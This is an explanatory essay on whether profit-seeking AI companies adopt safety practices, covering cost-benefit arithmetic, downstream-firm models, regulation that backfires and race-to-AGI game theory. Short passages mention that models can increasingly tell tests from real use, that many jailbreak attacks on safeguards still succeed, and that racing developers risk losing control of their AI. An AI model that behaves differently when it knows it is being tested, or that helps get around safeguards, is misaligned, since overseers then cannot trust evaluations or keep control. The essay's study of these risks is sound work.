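# Will profit-seeking companies adopt AI safety practices? Incentives for large and small firms

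## Which practices, which firms, and who gains from safety

AI safety practices are the steps a company takes to prevent or limit harm from its AI, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft or letting an outside auditor examine it. They take time and money, and much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people outside the company, so a profit-seeking company may not adopt them. The answer may differ between Google and a twenty-person firm selling a chatbot. Economists have studied companies' incentives to make products safe since at least the 1970s, but the evidence on AI is newer. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and drew on economic theory and other fields instead.

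### The practices and who benefits from them

The second edition of that survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists several dozen practices that developers (companies that train AI models) use to manage risk. Eight of them matter most for the question of incentives. The report does not sort them by who gains, but what each practice prevents gives a fair idea.

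Testing before release means giving a model set tasks to measure what it can do, and hiring "red teams" to act as attackers and look for ways to make it misbehave. Who gains depends on the test. A test that catches invented facts or faulty code protects customers, and so protects sales, while a test of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon protects almost only outsiders. The same is true of refusals and filters. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and use separate software to screen inputs and outputs. A filter that keeps a shop's chatbot from insulting shoppers helps the shop. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions helps strangers, and paying customers may notice only that it sometimes refuses a harmless question. Filters also use extra computing power, which the company has to buy.

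Private and public interests align most closely on security, meaning the protection of a model against theft and tampering. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so its owner has a strong reason to protect it. The public benefits too, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Monitoring, which means watching how people use a model after release and closing the accounts of those who abuse it, also tends to serve the company's interests, because the company learns about faults before they spread. Closing a fraudster's account also protects the fraudster's victims, who are rarely the company's customers.

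The other four practices benefit outsiders more than the firm. In a staged release, the developer first offers a model to a limited group, or only through an online service it controls, so that it can still correct or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This delays revenue. In an outside audit, independent reviewers check the model or whether the company follows its own rules. Audits are most useful to people who would otherwise have to take the company's word, although a firm may gain if large customers or investors ask for proof. Incident reporting means recording and sharing cases in which AI did harm. It helps everybody who can learn from the mistake, including competitors, but embarrasses the firm that reports. Written conditions for stopping commit a developer in advance to hold a model back if tests show a given danger. They usually form part of a safety framework, a written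 policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company would halt further development at the "Critical" level until specified safeguards exist. Such a condition applies when the model is at its most capable and probably its most valuable.

Practices that catch ordinary faults tend to recover some of their cost, while those aimed at rare and very large harms mostly do not. There is a slight sign of this in companies' research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. It also identified two approaches that academics and civil society were exploring but that the three companies had published nothing on. This is weak evidence of neglect,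 because companies do not publish everything they work on and the two approaches were still at an early stage.

### Five classes of firm

A firm's size affects what it can afford, what it stands to lose, and how much of any harm it could pay for.

Large, diversified companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) sell AI alongside advertising, software, cloud computing or retail. They can spread the cost of a safety team over a very large business, but an AI scandal could damage the rest of that business. Specialised frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also train some of the most capable models at any given time, but almost all of their income comes from those models. A month's delay or a collapse of trust therefore affects almost everything they earn. Few companies can join either group because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020,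 according to an estimate reported by Bengio and colleagues.

Smaller developers, such as Mistral in France, train their own models with less money. A battery of tests costs roughly the same whoever runs it, so it takes up a larger share of their budgets. Some may also be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters them. Cohere, another smaller developer, still has a written safety framework, which covers insecure code and illegal discrimination in ordinary use as well as malicious use. A business customer would notice insecure code or discrimination and might well be sued over it, which fits the idea that firms first address the dangers their customers care about.

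Downstream firms use a model that another company trained, or build products on it. Those that build products can add filters and train the model further. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and assumes that the agencies, not the model's provider, pay for the damage. In this analysis, which leaves out catastrophic risks, the provider may invest too little in safety. The last and presumably by far the largest class is firms that only use AI, such as an accountant's office that drafts letters with it. They cannot change the model, but they can choose a supplier carefully, restrict what staff use AI for and check the output. Most of the benefit goes to them and their clients.

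### Voluntary and mandated adoption

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow a safety practice that no law requires, while a mandated practice is one that the law requires, with a penalty for failing to follow it. Most of what developers do about risk is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges in December 2024. The European Union, California and South Korea have since turned some practices into legal duties. Some practices are partly voluntary and partly mandated. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they sign it as a way of complying with a binding law.

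Some developers are asking for a mandate. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. His proposals in that essay include risk assessments before training, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside the companies (summarised in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). He also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

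The simplest explanation for why a company would want to be regulated is that a law also binds its rivals, which removes the disadvantage of being careful alone. A less flattering explanation is that a rule may cost a rich company little and a poorer challenger a great deal. Amodei has acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules for its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that companies racing for market share and investors' money should not be left to regulate themselves.

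### External harm and a $4 million decision

External harm, which falls on people other than the company and which the company does not pay for, is central to Bengio and colleagues' account of market failure. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to a source. In their example, AI makes sexual images of real people without consent, and the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not include. Legal liability could in principle make the company pay for such harm, but it is unclear how well existing law does this for AI, because outsiders can seldom trace a harm to one design choice, and model developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Competition adds to the problem, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers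 to a less cautious one.

A worked example shows how much depends on who pays. The figures are invented. Suppose a practice costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $15 million a year to $5 million, so the practice avoids $10 million of harm for $4 million, and society as a whole is $6 million better off. Now suppose the firm would bear only 20% of the cost of an accident, through lawsuits, lost sales and repairs. Its own saving is $2 million. It would be paying $4 million to save $2 million, and it declines. In general a firm that looks only at profit adopts the practice when

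share of harm it bears × fall in probability × size of harm > cost of the practice.

With these figures, the share has to exceed 40%. A firm that declines may know all the numbers and have calculated correctly.

Customers, competitors and regulators could each change the firm's decision in this example. If the practice also brought in $3 million of profit from customers who value safety, a firm bearing 20% of the harm would gain $5 million for its $4 million and would adopt the practice. If the practice instead delayed a product and lost the firm $3 million in profit to a rival, the total cost would be $7 million, and adoption would be profitable only if the firm bore more than 70% of the harm. Under a mandate, the original firm would adopt the practice if the expected penalty for not doing so exceeded $2 million a year.

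Firm size also affects the incentive to adopt a practice. A developer with $50 million in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $500 million loss, however strict the law. The practice would therefore save the developer at most $1 million a year, too little to justify the $4 million cost. But a small firm with few users may only be capable of causing a $50 million accident. The practice would then prevent only $1 million of harm in total, which isn't worth spending $4 million on, so low spending by small firms doesn't by itself prove that they spend too little.

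Real companies do not have such figures. Nobody can say with confidence that a given practice cuts the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%, and developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### The argument in six steps

The case for expecting trouble can be set out as a chain.

1. Safety practices cost a company money and time.
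2. Part of their benefit goes to people other than the company and its customers.
3. Rivals gain by skipping them.
4. So firms that put profit first adopt fewer of them than would be best for everyone.
5. The harm that results reaches the public.
6. So society becomes vulnerable.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, comes closest to stating the first four steps in full. It lists the costs of safety as collecting and checking data, testing, slower development, limits on performance and forgoing lucrative products. Companies recover some of this money. Customers may pay more for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer, and a good reputation helps with regulators and courts. It may also help with hiring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying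 that many recruits came to Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them this. thezvi reasonably worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in.

Outsiders clearly share in the benefit of safety. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers, yet pedestrians cannot pay Volkswagen for better brakes.

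The claim that rivals gain by skipping safety is much less certain. It holds only if moving fast brings an advantage, and in many markets it doesn't, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues concede this, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also cite work suggesting that a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so much depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei (2026), writing from inside the industry, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and that Anthropic has tried to start a race in the other direction, with companies competing on safety. Both races may be happening, for different practices.

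Even if costs, outside benefits and rivalry are as described, firms will invest too little in safety only if customers, courts and regulators don't give them enough incentive to invest more. Customers can't easily do this because they can hardly judge the safety of a complex model themselves. The argument also assumes that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption as a kind of worst case but say they do not find it plausible, because people who care about the effects of their work run and staff these companies. Anthropic's six-week delay may reflect such concern, or it may be a sensible investment by a company whose business depends on trust, and outsiders can't tell which.

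Skipping a safety practice harms the public only if the practice works, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence of real-world effectiveness, partly because so few companies report incidents or monitor results in a way that others can use. Outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their own frameworks, no standard external audit exists, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Tests are also less informative because models can increasingly distinguish them from real use, and a red team's failure to find problems doesn't prove that the risk is low. Results for individual techniques are somewhat better. Removing dangerous material from training data can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, and attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, though one public effort still collected over 60,000 successful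 attacks against leading models. This uncertainty affects the $4 million decision. If the practice cut the chance of an accident only from 3% to 2.5%, it would avoid $2.5 million of harm, less than its cost, so skipping it would not leave society worse off.

Vulnerability is a stronger claim than harm because it implies damage on a scale, or of a kind, that people cannot easily absorb or repair. Whether they can depends on hospitals, banks, power companies and governments as well as AI developers. Such damage is plausible for AI because a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. If one developer skips a test, it can put a fault into all of them at once.

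## Economic models in which safety raises profit

In models by economists and computer scientists, a company that cares only about profit will buy some safety without a legal requirement if accidents cost it enough. How much it buys depends on its size, its competitors and how much its suppliers have already spent on safety. The models are algebraic and don't use measurements of real companies, so they are a better guide to the direction of an incentive than to its strength.

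### A travel agency's safety budget

The travel agencies that Tsoy describes, which pay for the bad advice their chatbots give, act after the developer has trained the model. The companies move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
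4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

At each step the companies foresee how the others will respond later. Once an agency has adopted the chatbot, each sale costs it

a + b / N^β.

Here N is the number of examples used to train the chatbot in safety, such as a customer's question with a proper answer. The cost of a sale with a perfectly trained chatbot is a. Accidents add to this cost through fines and lost reputation. The extra cost is b when N is 1, and β sets how fast it falls as N grows. If β is 1, doubling N halves the extra cost. Tsoy takes the form of this relationship from research on how the errors of AI models shrink with more data.

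N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples the agency buys and n is the number the developer supplies (counting the model's initial safety as one example). The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they are less relevant to travel bookings. At ρ = 0.5, a million of the developer's examples are worth a thousand of the agency's.

The agency then chooses k to make the sum of its accident costs and training costs as small as possible:

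A × b / N^β + λ × k.

The price of one example is λ. A is the profit the agency loses for each dollar added to the cost of a sale. It is somewhat larger than the number of sales, because an agency whose costs rise also loses business to its rivals. The agency keeps buying examples until the next one costs as much as it saves, which happens when

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The agency buys k examples. If the developer has contributed almost nothing, k equals this target. Otherwise, k is the target minus the developer's contribution.

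Suppose a hypothetical agency has an A of 1 million, b is $10, β is 1 and each example costs $10. Its target is the square root of 1 million, or 1,000 examples. These cost $10,000 and reduce its accident costs to $10,000, about a cent per booking. More examples would cost more than they saved.

### Large firms, small firms and fixed costs

A second agency with 100 times the sales would have an A of 100 million. Its target would be 10,000 examples, because with β = 1 the target grows with the square root of A. It would spend $100,000 on safety, ten times as much as the smaller agency in total but a tenth as much per sale. Its chatbot would be safer, with a tenth of the accident cost per booking, because each example it buys improves 100 times as many conversations. Its total accident costs would still be ten times as high, because it has so many more customers. A lower β widens the gap in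 spending. At β = 0.5, the large agency would spend about 22 times as much as the small one.

This comparison extends Tsoy's main model, in which all firms are identical. In an appendix, the firms' costs differ and each firm's A is proportional to its output, which makes the extension natural. The extension is most reliable for firms in separate markets, because the formula's approximations require every firm's profit margin to be large compared with the chatbot's effect on its costs. A firm a hundred times smaller than a direct competitor may not meet that condition.

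If the developer's contribution is worth 1,000 examples, the small agency buys none and the large one buys 9,000. So a small firm with no safety budget may be sensibly relying on its supplier.

The formula also assumes that a firm can buy safety one example at a time, but an outside audit has little value unless it is completed. A $500,000 audit takes 10% of annual revenue at a company that earns $5 million and 0.01% at one that earns $5 billion. If the audit prevented losses worth 0.1% of revenue, it would save the large company $5 million but the small one only $5,000, so only the large company would buy it. A company would need revenue of $500 million for the audit to pay for itself. Real audits presumably cost more at companies with more models to examine, which would narrow the gap, and measured compliance costs are a better guide than these round figures.

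Small firms may therefore spend a larger share of their sales than large firms do on safety measures available in small amounts, such as filters and extra training, and nothing on measures with a high minimum price. A developer can ease this problem by paying for an audit once and spreading the cost over all its customers.

### Competition and the developer's fee

Each agency in Tsoy's model tends to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it sells more, but some of the extra sales come from other agencies. That part of its gain is only a transfer within the industry. Since all the agencies spend money to take customers from one another, these gains largely cancel out.

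Whether that is too much safety depends on whose interests count. The table shows the results of Tsoy's formulas for five firms that sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1.

| Aim | Safety level the firms choose, compared with the best level for that aim |
|---|---|
| Highest total profit for the industry, developer included | 1.9 times |
| Highest profits plus customers' gains from the product | 1.1 times |
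| The same, less harm to consumers equal to the firms' own accident costs | 0.8 times |
| The same, less harm to consumers four times the firms' own accident costs | 0.5 times |

Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds customers' gains to profits but excludes any harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. A separate appendix includes that harm, and the calculation here assumes that enough training could remove nearly all of it. When the harm is four times the firms' own costs, the firms bear a fifth of the total, like the firm that declined to spend $4 million, and they stop at about half the best level of training. Competition can therefore push firms to train more than is best for their industry but still far less than is best for everybody.

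Adding competitors can reduce safety. If the number of firms in this example rises from two to five, each firm's target drops by about 20%, because each has fewer sales to protect.

A company can spend generously on safety and still release its product too soon. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) conclude in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to release harmfully early, even when they would have waited long enough if they had acted together. Competition can also delay release, as firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The pressure to hurry is probably greatest where firms race for first place, as in the model reported in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

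The developer's incentives are weaker than the agencies'. Its safety training helps every agency, but the developer collects only part of the gain, through fees it negotiates after it has paid for the training. In Tsoy's model, bargaining power determines how the gain is divided. If the developer has half the power and charges a flat subscription, it gets half of what better training saves each agency, so it provides too little training. If ρ is also 0.5, and the agencies still buy some examples themselves, the developer supplies only a quarter of the examples that would maximise joint profit. Charging per use weakens its incentive further, because this raises the agencies' running costs and leaves less profit to share. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

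A developer with enough customers may still invest so much that the agencies don't need to add anything. Agencies that use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, don't get this benefit. In Tsoy's analysis, they have to provide the extra training themselves, and their products are generally less safe.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

A rule's effect depends on which company it binds. Suppose the developer's training is worth 400 examples to the small agency, which buys another 600 to reach its target of 1,000. A law requiring every travel chatbot to have the equivalent of 800 examples would change nothing. A requirement of 1,500 would make the chatbot safer, but the agency would pay $5,000 for training to save about $3,300 in accidents, and a strict enough requirement would make it give up the chatbot.

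A law could instead require the developer to supply the equivalent of 700 examples. The agency would then cut its own purchases from 600 to 300, and its chatbot would be as safe as before. Only a requirement above 1,000 would make this agency's chatbot safer, but a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

Fines work by raising b. If they made accidents four times as costly to the agency, its target would double to 2,000 examples. A subsidy that cut the price of an example from $10 to $2.50 would have the same effect. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies cost public money, but a subsidy to the developer could replace the payment that the agencies fail to organise. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer would not change safety in this model, because the developer would raise its fees to cover it.

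These results rely on perfect enforcement. Tsoy assumes inspectors can measure safety accurately and fines are large enough to stop anyone evading the rules, which is optimistic given how uncertain today's tests are. The results also concern everyday errors, such as rude replies and unqualified advice. Unlike catastrophes, these errors happen often enough for a company to learn how quickly training reduces them, and each is small enough for the company to pay for.

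### A weak rule that lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never makes a product less safe, provided the companies stay in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak regulation can. Its basic model has one developer and one specialist, a downstream firm that adapts the developer's AI model to a particular use. Safety is a number that starts at zero. The developer raises it first, the specialist may then raise it further, and each company's cost grows with the square of what it adds. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share in proportions they agree on before either spends anything.

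In one example, every cost and price equals 1. If the companies split revenue evenly and no law applies, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.5. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point, so the developer adds no safety. The specialist provides all the safety and stops at the legal minimum, so the product's safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

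With the same even split, a lower minimum of 0.38 causes a larger drop in safety, of almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving everything to the specialist. Any minimum above 0.5 that the companies can still meet at a profit raises safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this kind in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some weak rule that backfires. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Some rules backfired there too, when the requirement was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

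A rule for both companies does much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking the agreement. A company therefore has another reason to ask for regulation, which would bind its business partners as well as its rivals. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues that lawmakers should ask what each company in the chain needs to contribute, instead of looking for the single company best placed to prevent harm.

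Tsoy attributes the disagreement between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' cost function and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The downstream firm's behaviour shows how the disagreement arises. A travel agency has a safety target and does whatever work the developer leaves undone to reach it, so the developer cannot exploit a legal minimum below that target. The specialist has no target and, without a law, adds the same amount of safety to whatever it receives. A developer that does less therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue, a penalty that a legal minimum removes.

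The timing of the bargaining also matters. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates after training its AI, so poor training lowers its fee. A revenue share agreed in advance protects a developer that does little. Many real developers sell access at published prices, which fits neither model exactly, so neither reliably predicts how a particular law will turn out. The safer conclusion is that a rule for downstream firms alone carries a risk that a rule for the whole chain avoids.

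### Newcomers under less scrutiny

Tsoy assumes that more safety training does not make a product less useful. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, assume that it does, for example by making a model hedge too much or refuse a customer's request. They compare an established company with a newcomer, each of which divides its training data between performance and safety. A company damages its reputation if its safety violations exceed a limit, which is stricter for the established company because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The newcomer can enter the market once its model performs at least as well as the established company's.

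A newcomer may need surprisingly little data to compete with an established company. The established company has to give up some performance to make its model safer, and beyond a certain point more data cannot make up for the loss. A newcomer with limited data can therefore match a rival with infinite data. Jagadeesan and colleagues also calculate how much data the newcomer needs, using an estimate from earlier research of how fast language models improve with data. While the established company's dataset is small, the newcomer's has to grow just as fast. Later, when the established company's data grows 16-fold, the newcomer's needs to grow only about eightfold, and eventually it need not grow at all. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety limits move closer together.

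In this model, safety protects the large company's profit by keeping it out of a scandal, while the small company profits because it doesn't have to be as safe. Exempting small companies from safety rules would therefore help them compete partly by letting them take more risk. But this result depends on a conflict between safety and performance, and many safety practices involve little or no such conflict. For example, faulty code is both unsafe and useless, so a small company gains nothing by selling it. The small company's advantage is also likely to be temporary, because it will attract more scrutiny if it wins many customers.

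### Repeat customers and what they can see

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A firm can always make a quick profit by selling a poor product at the price of a good one, but all buyers then learn of it and stop trusting the firm's promises. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the quick profit.

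In a fiercely competitive market, the price only just covers costs, so a firm has no future profits to lose and will always cheat. Firms maintain quality only if buyers pay a premium, a price somewhat above the cost of making a good product. Carl Shapiro, another economist, argued in 1983 that this premium is the firm's return on what it spent to build its reputation.

Under Klein and Leffler's condition, a firm facing an interest rate of 5% stays honest unless one year of cheating would bring in more than 21 times its normal annual profit. At 50%, the limit is three times. A start-up that may not exist in two years has reason to discount the future about that heavily, so reputation restrains it less than it restrains Microsoft. Klein and Leffler add that a large firm can profit from cheating for less time, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from it too. Money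 a firm has spent on its brand also keeps it honest, because the firm cannot recover that money if its customers leave.

These results depend on buyers finding out that a firm has dropped a safety practice. If the condition is extended to a case where they have only a 1% chance of discovering this each year, the limit at a 5% interest rate falls from 21 times normal profit to 1.2 times. The firm then drops any practice whose absence would raise its profit by more than 20%. For the start-up, a gain of just over 2% is enough. Even these figures overstate the effect of reputation, because they assume that a firm loses all its customers when it is discovered.

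A travel agency's customers soon notice a chatbot that misstates the terms of a booking, so the agency has good reason to fix it. But they cannot see whether the developer tested whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they may not know whose model they are using. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell who made a product, the loss of future sales from poor quality falls on every firm in the industry, including the careful ones. The careless firm therefore bears only part of that loss.

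## Economic models of a race between developers

Tsoy's travel agencies compete for customers by making their chatbots safer, but in a race, the reward for being first is so large that each developer gains by spending less time on safety. Most models of such races concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The developers in these models understand the danger, and many would prefer a slower race, but they still skimp on safety.

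### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, are about to release competing products. Each can spend six months on safety tests or skip them. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with Alpha's first in each cell.

| | Beta tests | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| Alpha skips | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, Alpha and Beta, each choose whether to do safety testing or skip it. If Beta tests, Alpha earns 8 by skipping and 5 by testing. If Beta skips, Alpha earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Alpha therefore skips whatever it expects Beta to do. Beta faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 2 each, although they would earn 5 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test would not help, because each company would gain 3 by breaking its promise if the other kept its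 own.

Now suppose that customers can find out who skipped the tests, and that many of them switch to a tested product if there is one. A company that skips alone then earns 4 instead of 8. If both skip, customers have nothing safer to switch to, so each company still earns 2. Alpha now earns more by testing if Beta tests (5 against 4) and by skipping if Beta skips (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Both testing and both skipping are equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. With these figures, Alpha can expect to earn more by testing if it thinks Beta is more likely than not to test.

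### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view in a payoff table and disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the objection with algebra. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. Winning is worth W, losing to the other side costs the same amount, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer a loss of D. If the other side holds back, building pays only when the chance of losing control is below

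W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and an assurance game above it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the point is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the two sides may still struggle to agree. Once one side builds, the other gains nothing by holding back, because the danger exists anyway. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and the same values, each side would hold back only if it were at least 44% confident that the other would too.

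The objection is also weaker for a company that seeks only profit, because it can lose no more than it owns. If the prize equals everything the company could lose, the dividing line rises to 50%, and if the prize is ten times as large, it rises to 91%. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where a disaster wipes out only the careless player's own winnings, has a similar dividing line, at a risk of 51.5%. A chief executive who fears for their own life may be playing an assurance game while the company's shareholders are not. The essay is also about whether to build superintelligence at all. Skipping one round of tests is a smaller decision that probably adds far less than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

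### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

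A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. A company that would earn nothing if a rival won has an enmity of 1, because the rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The team stops cutting when these effects balance, at a safety level of

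μ / (e × n),

or at 1 if this comes to more than 1. Here e is enmity, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Extra teams reduce safety because each team expects to win less often, and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. A wide spread of capabilities increases safety, because skimping on precautions is then less likely to decide the race.

The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

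| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake it. This knowledge is dangerous because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions.

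More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capabilities, and these matter much more than precautions in determining who wins, an extra team can reduce the risk slightly. This is because the weakest teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Other researchers are less pessimistic about openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by two of them in which revealing capabilities reduced risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory. Companies may also need to see each other's progress to keep an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment, while the level of capability the world can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. When the firms are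 equally advanced, both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that a high risk of disaster rules out an endless race in this kind of model, while hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### More firms and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but reduces the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm regardless of which one caused it.

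If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. A firm without rivals hurries only to enjoy the benefits earlier, but a firm with nine equal rivals has much more to gain from getting ahead because it would otherwise lose the prize nine times out of ten.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though each expects a loss from doing so. Suppose, with invented figures, that safe AGI would earn its builder $100 billion, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The expected value of building AGI is $40 billion minus $60 billion, a loss of $20 billion, so a firm on its own would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected loss of $60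 billion. A firm that joins has an even chance of winning, which adds $20 billion in expected earnings and reduces its expected loss to $40 billion. It therefore joins, although both firms would be better off if neither did. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda also explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

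*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of even an enormous shared catastrophe deters no player from deploying. The risk enters every player's calculation in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. This is hard to reconcile with the pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down or would only let a rival win.

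In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely when it is above. A plausible reason is that firms value delay differently in the two cases. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI and hurry partly because they are impatient. Richer firms will reach AGI soon anyway, so extra speed saves them little time, and they can put more into safety. Above the critical number, AGI is bad for firms on average, and the wish to postpone it is one of the few things holding them back. Once its rivals are richer and faster, a single firm can hardly delay AGI by holding back, so it stops doing so.

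A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. The researchers also see merit in a public AGI project that puts safety first, because it might encourage private firms to be more cautious.

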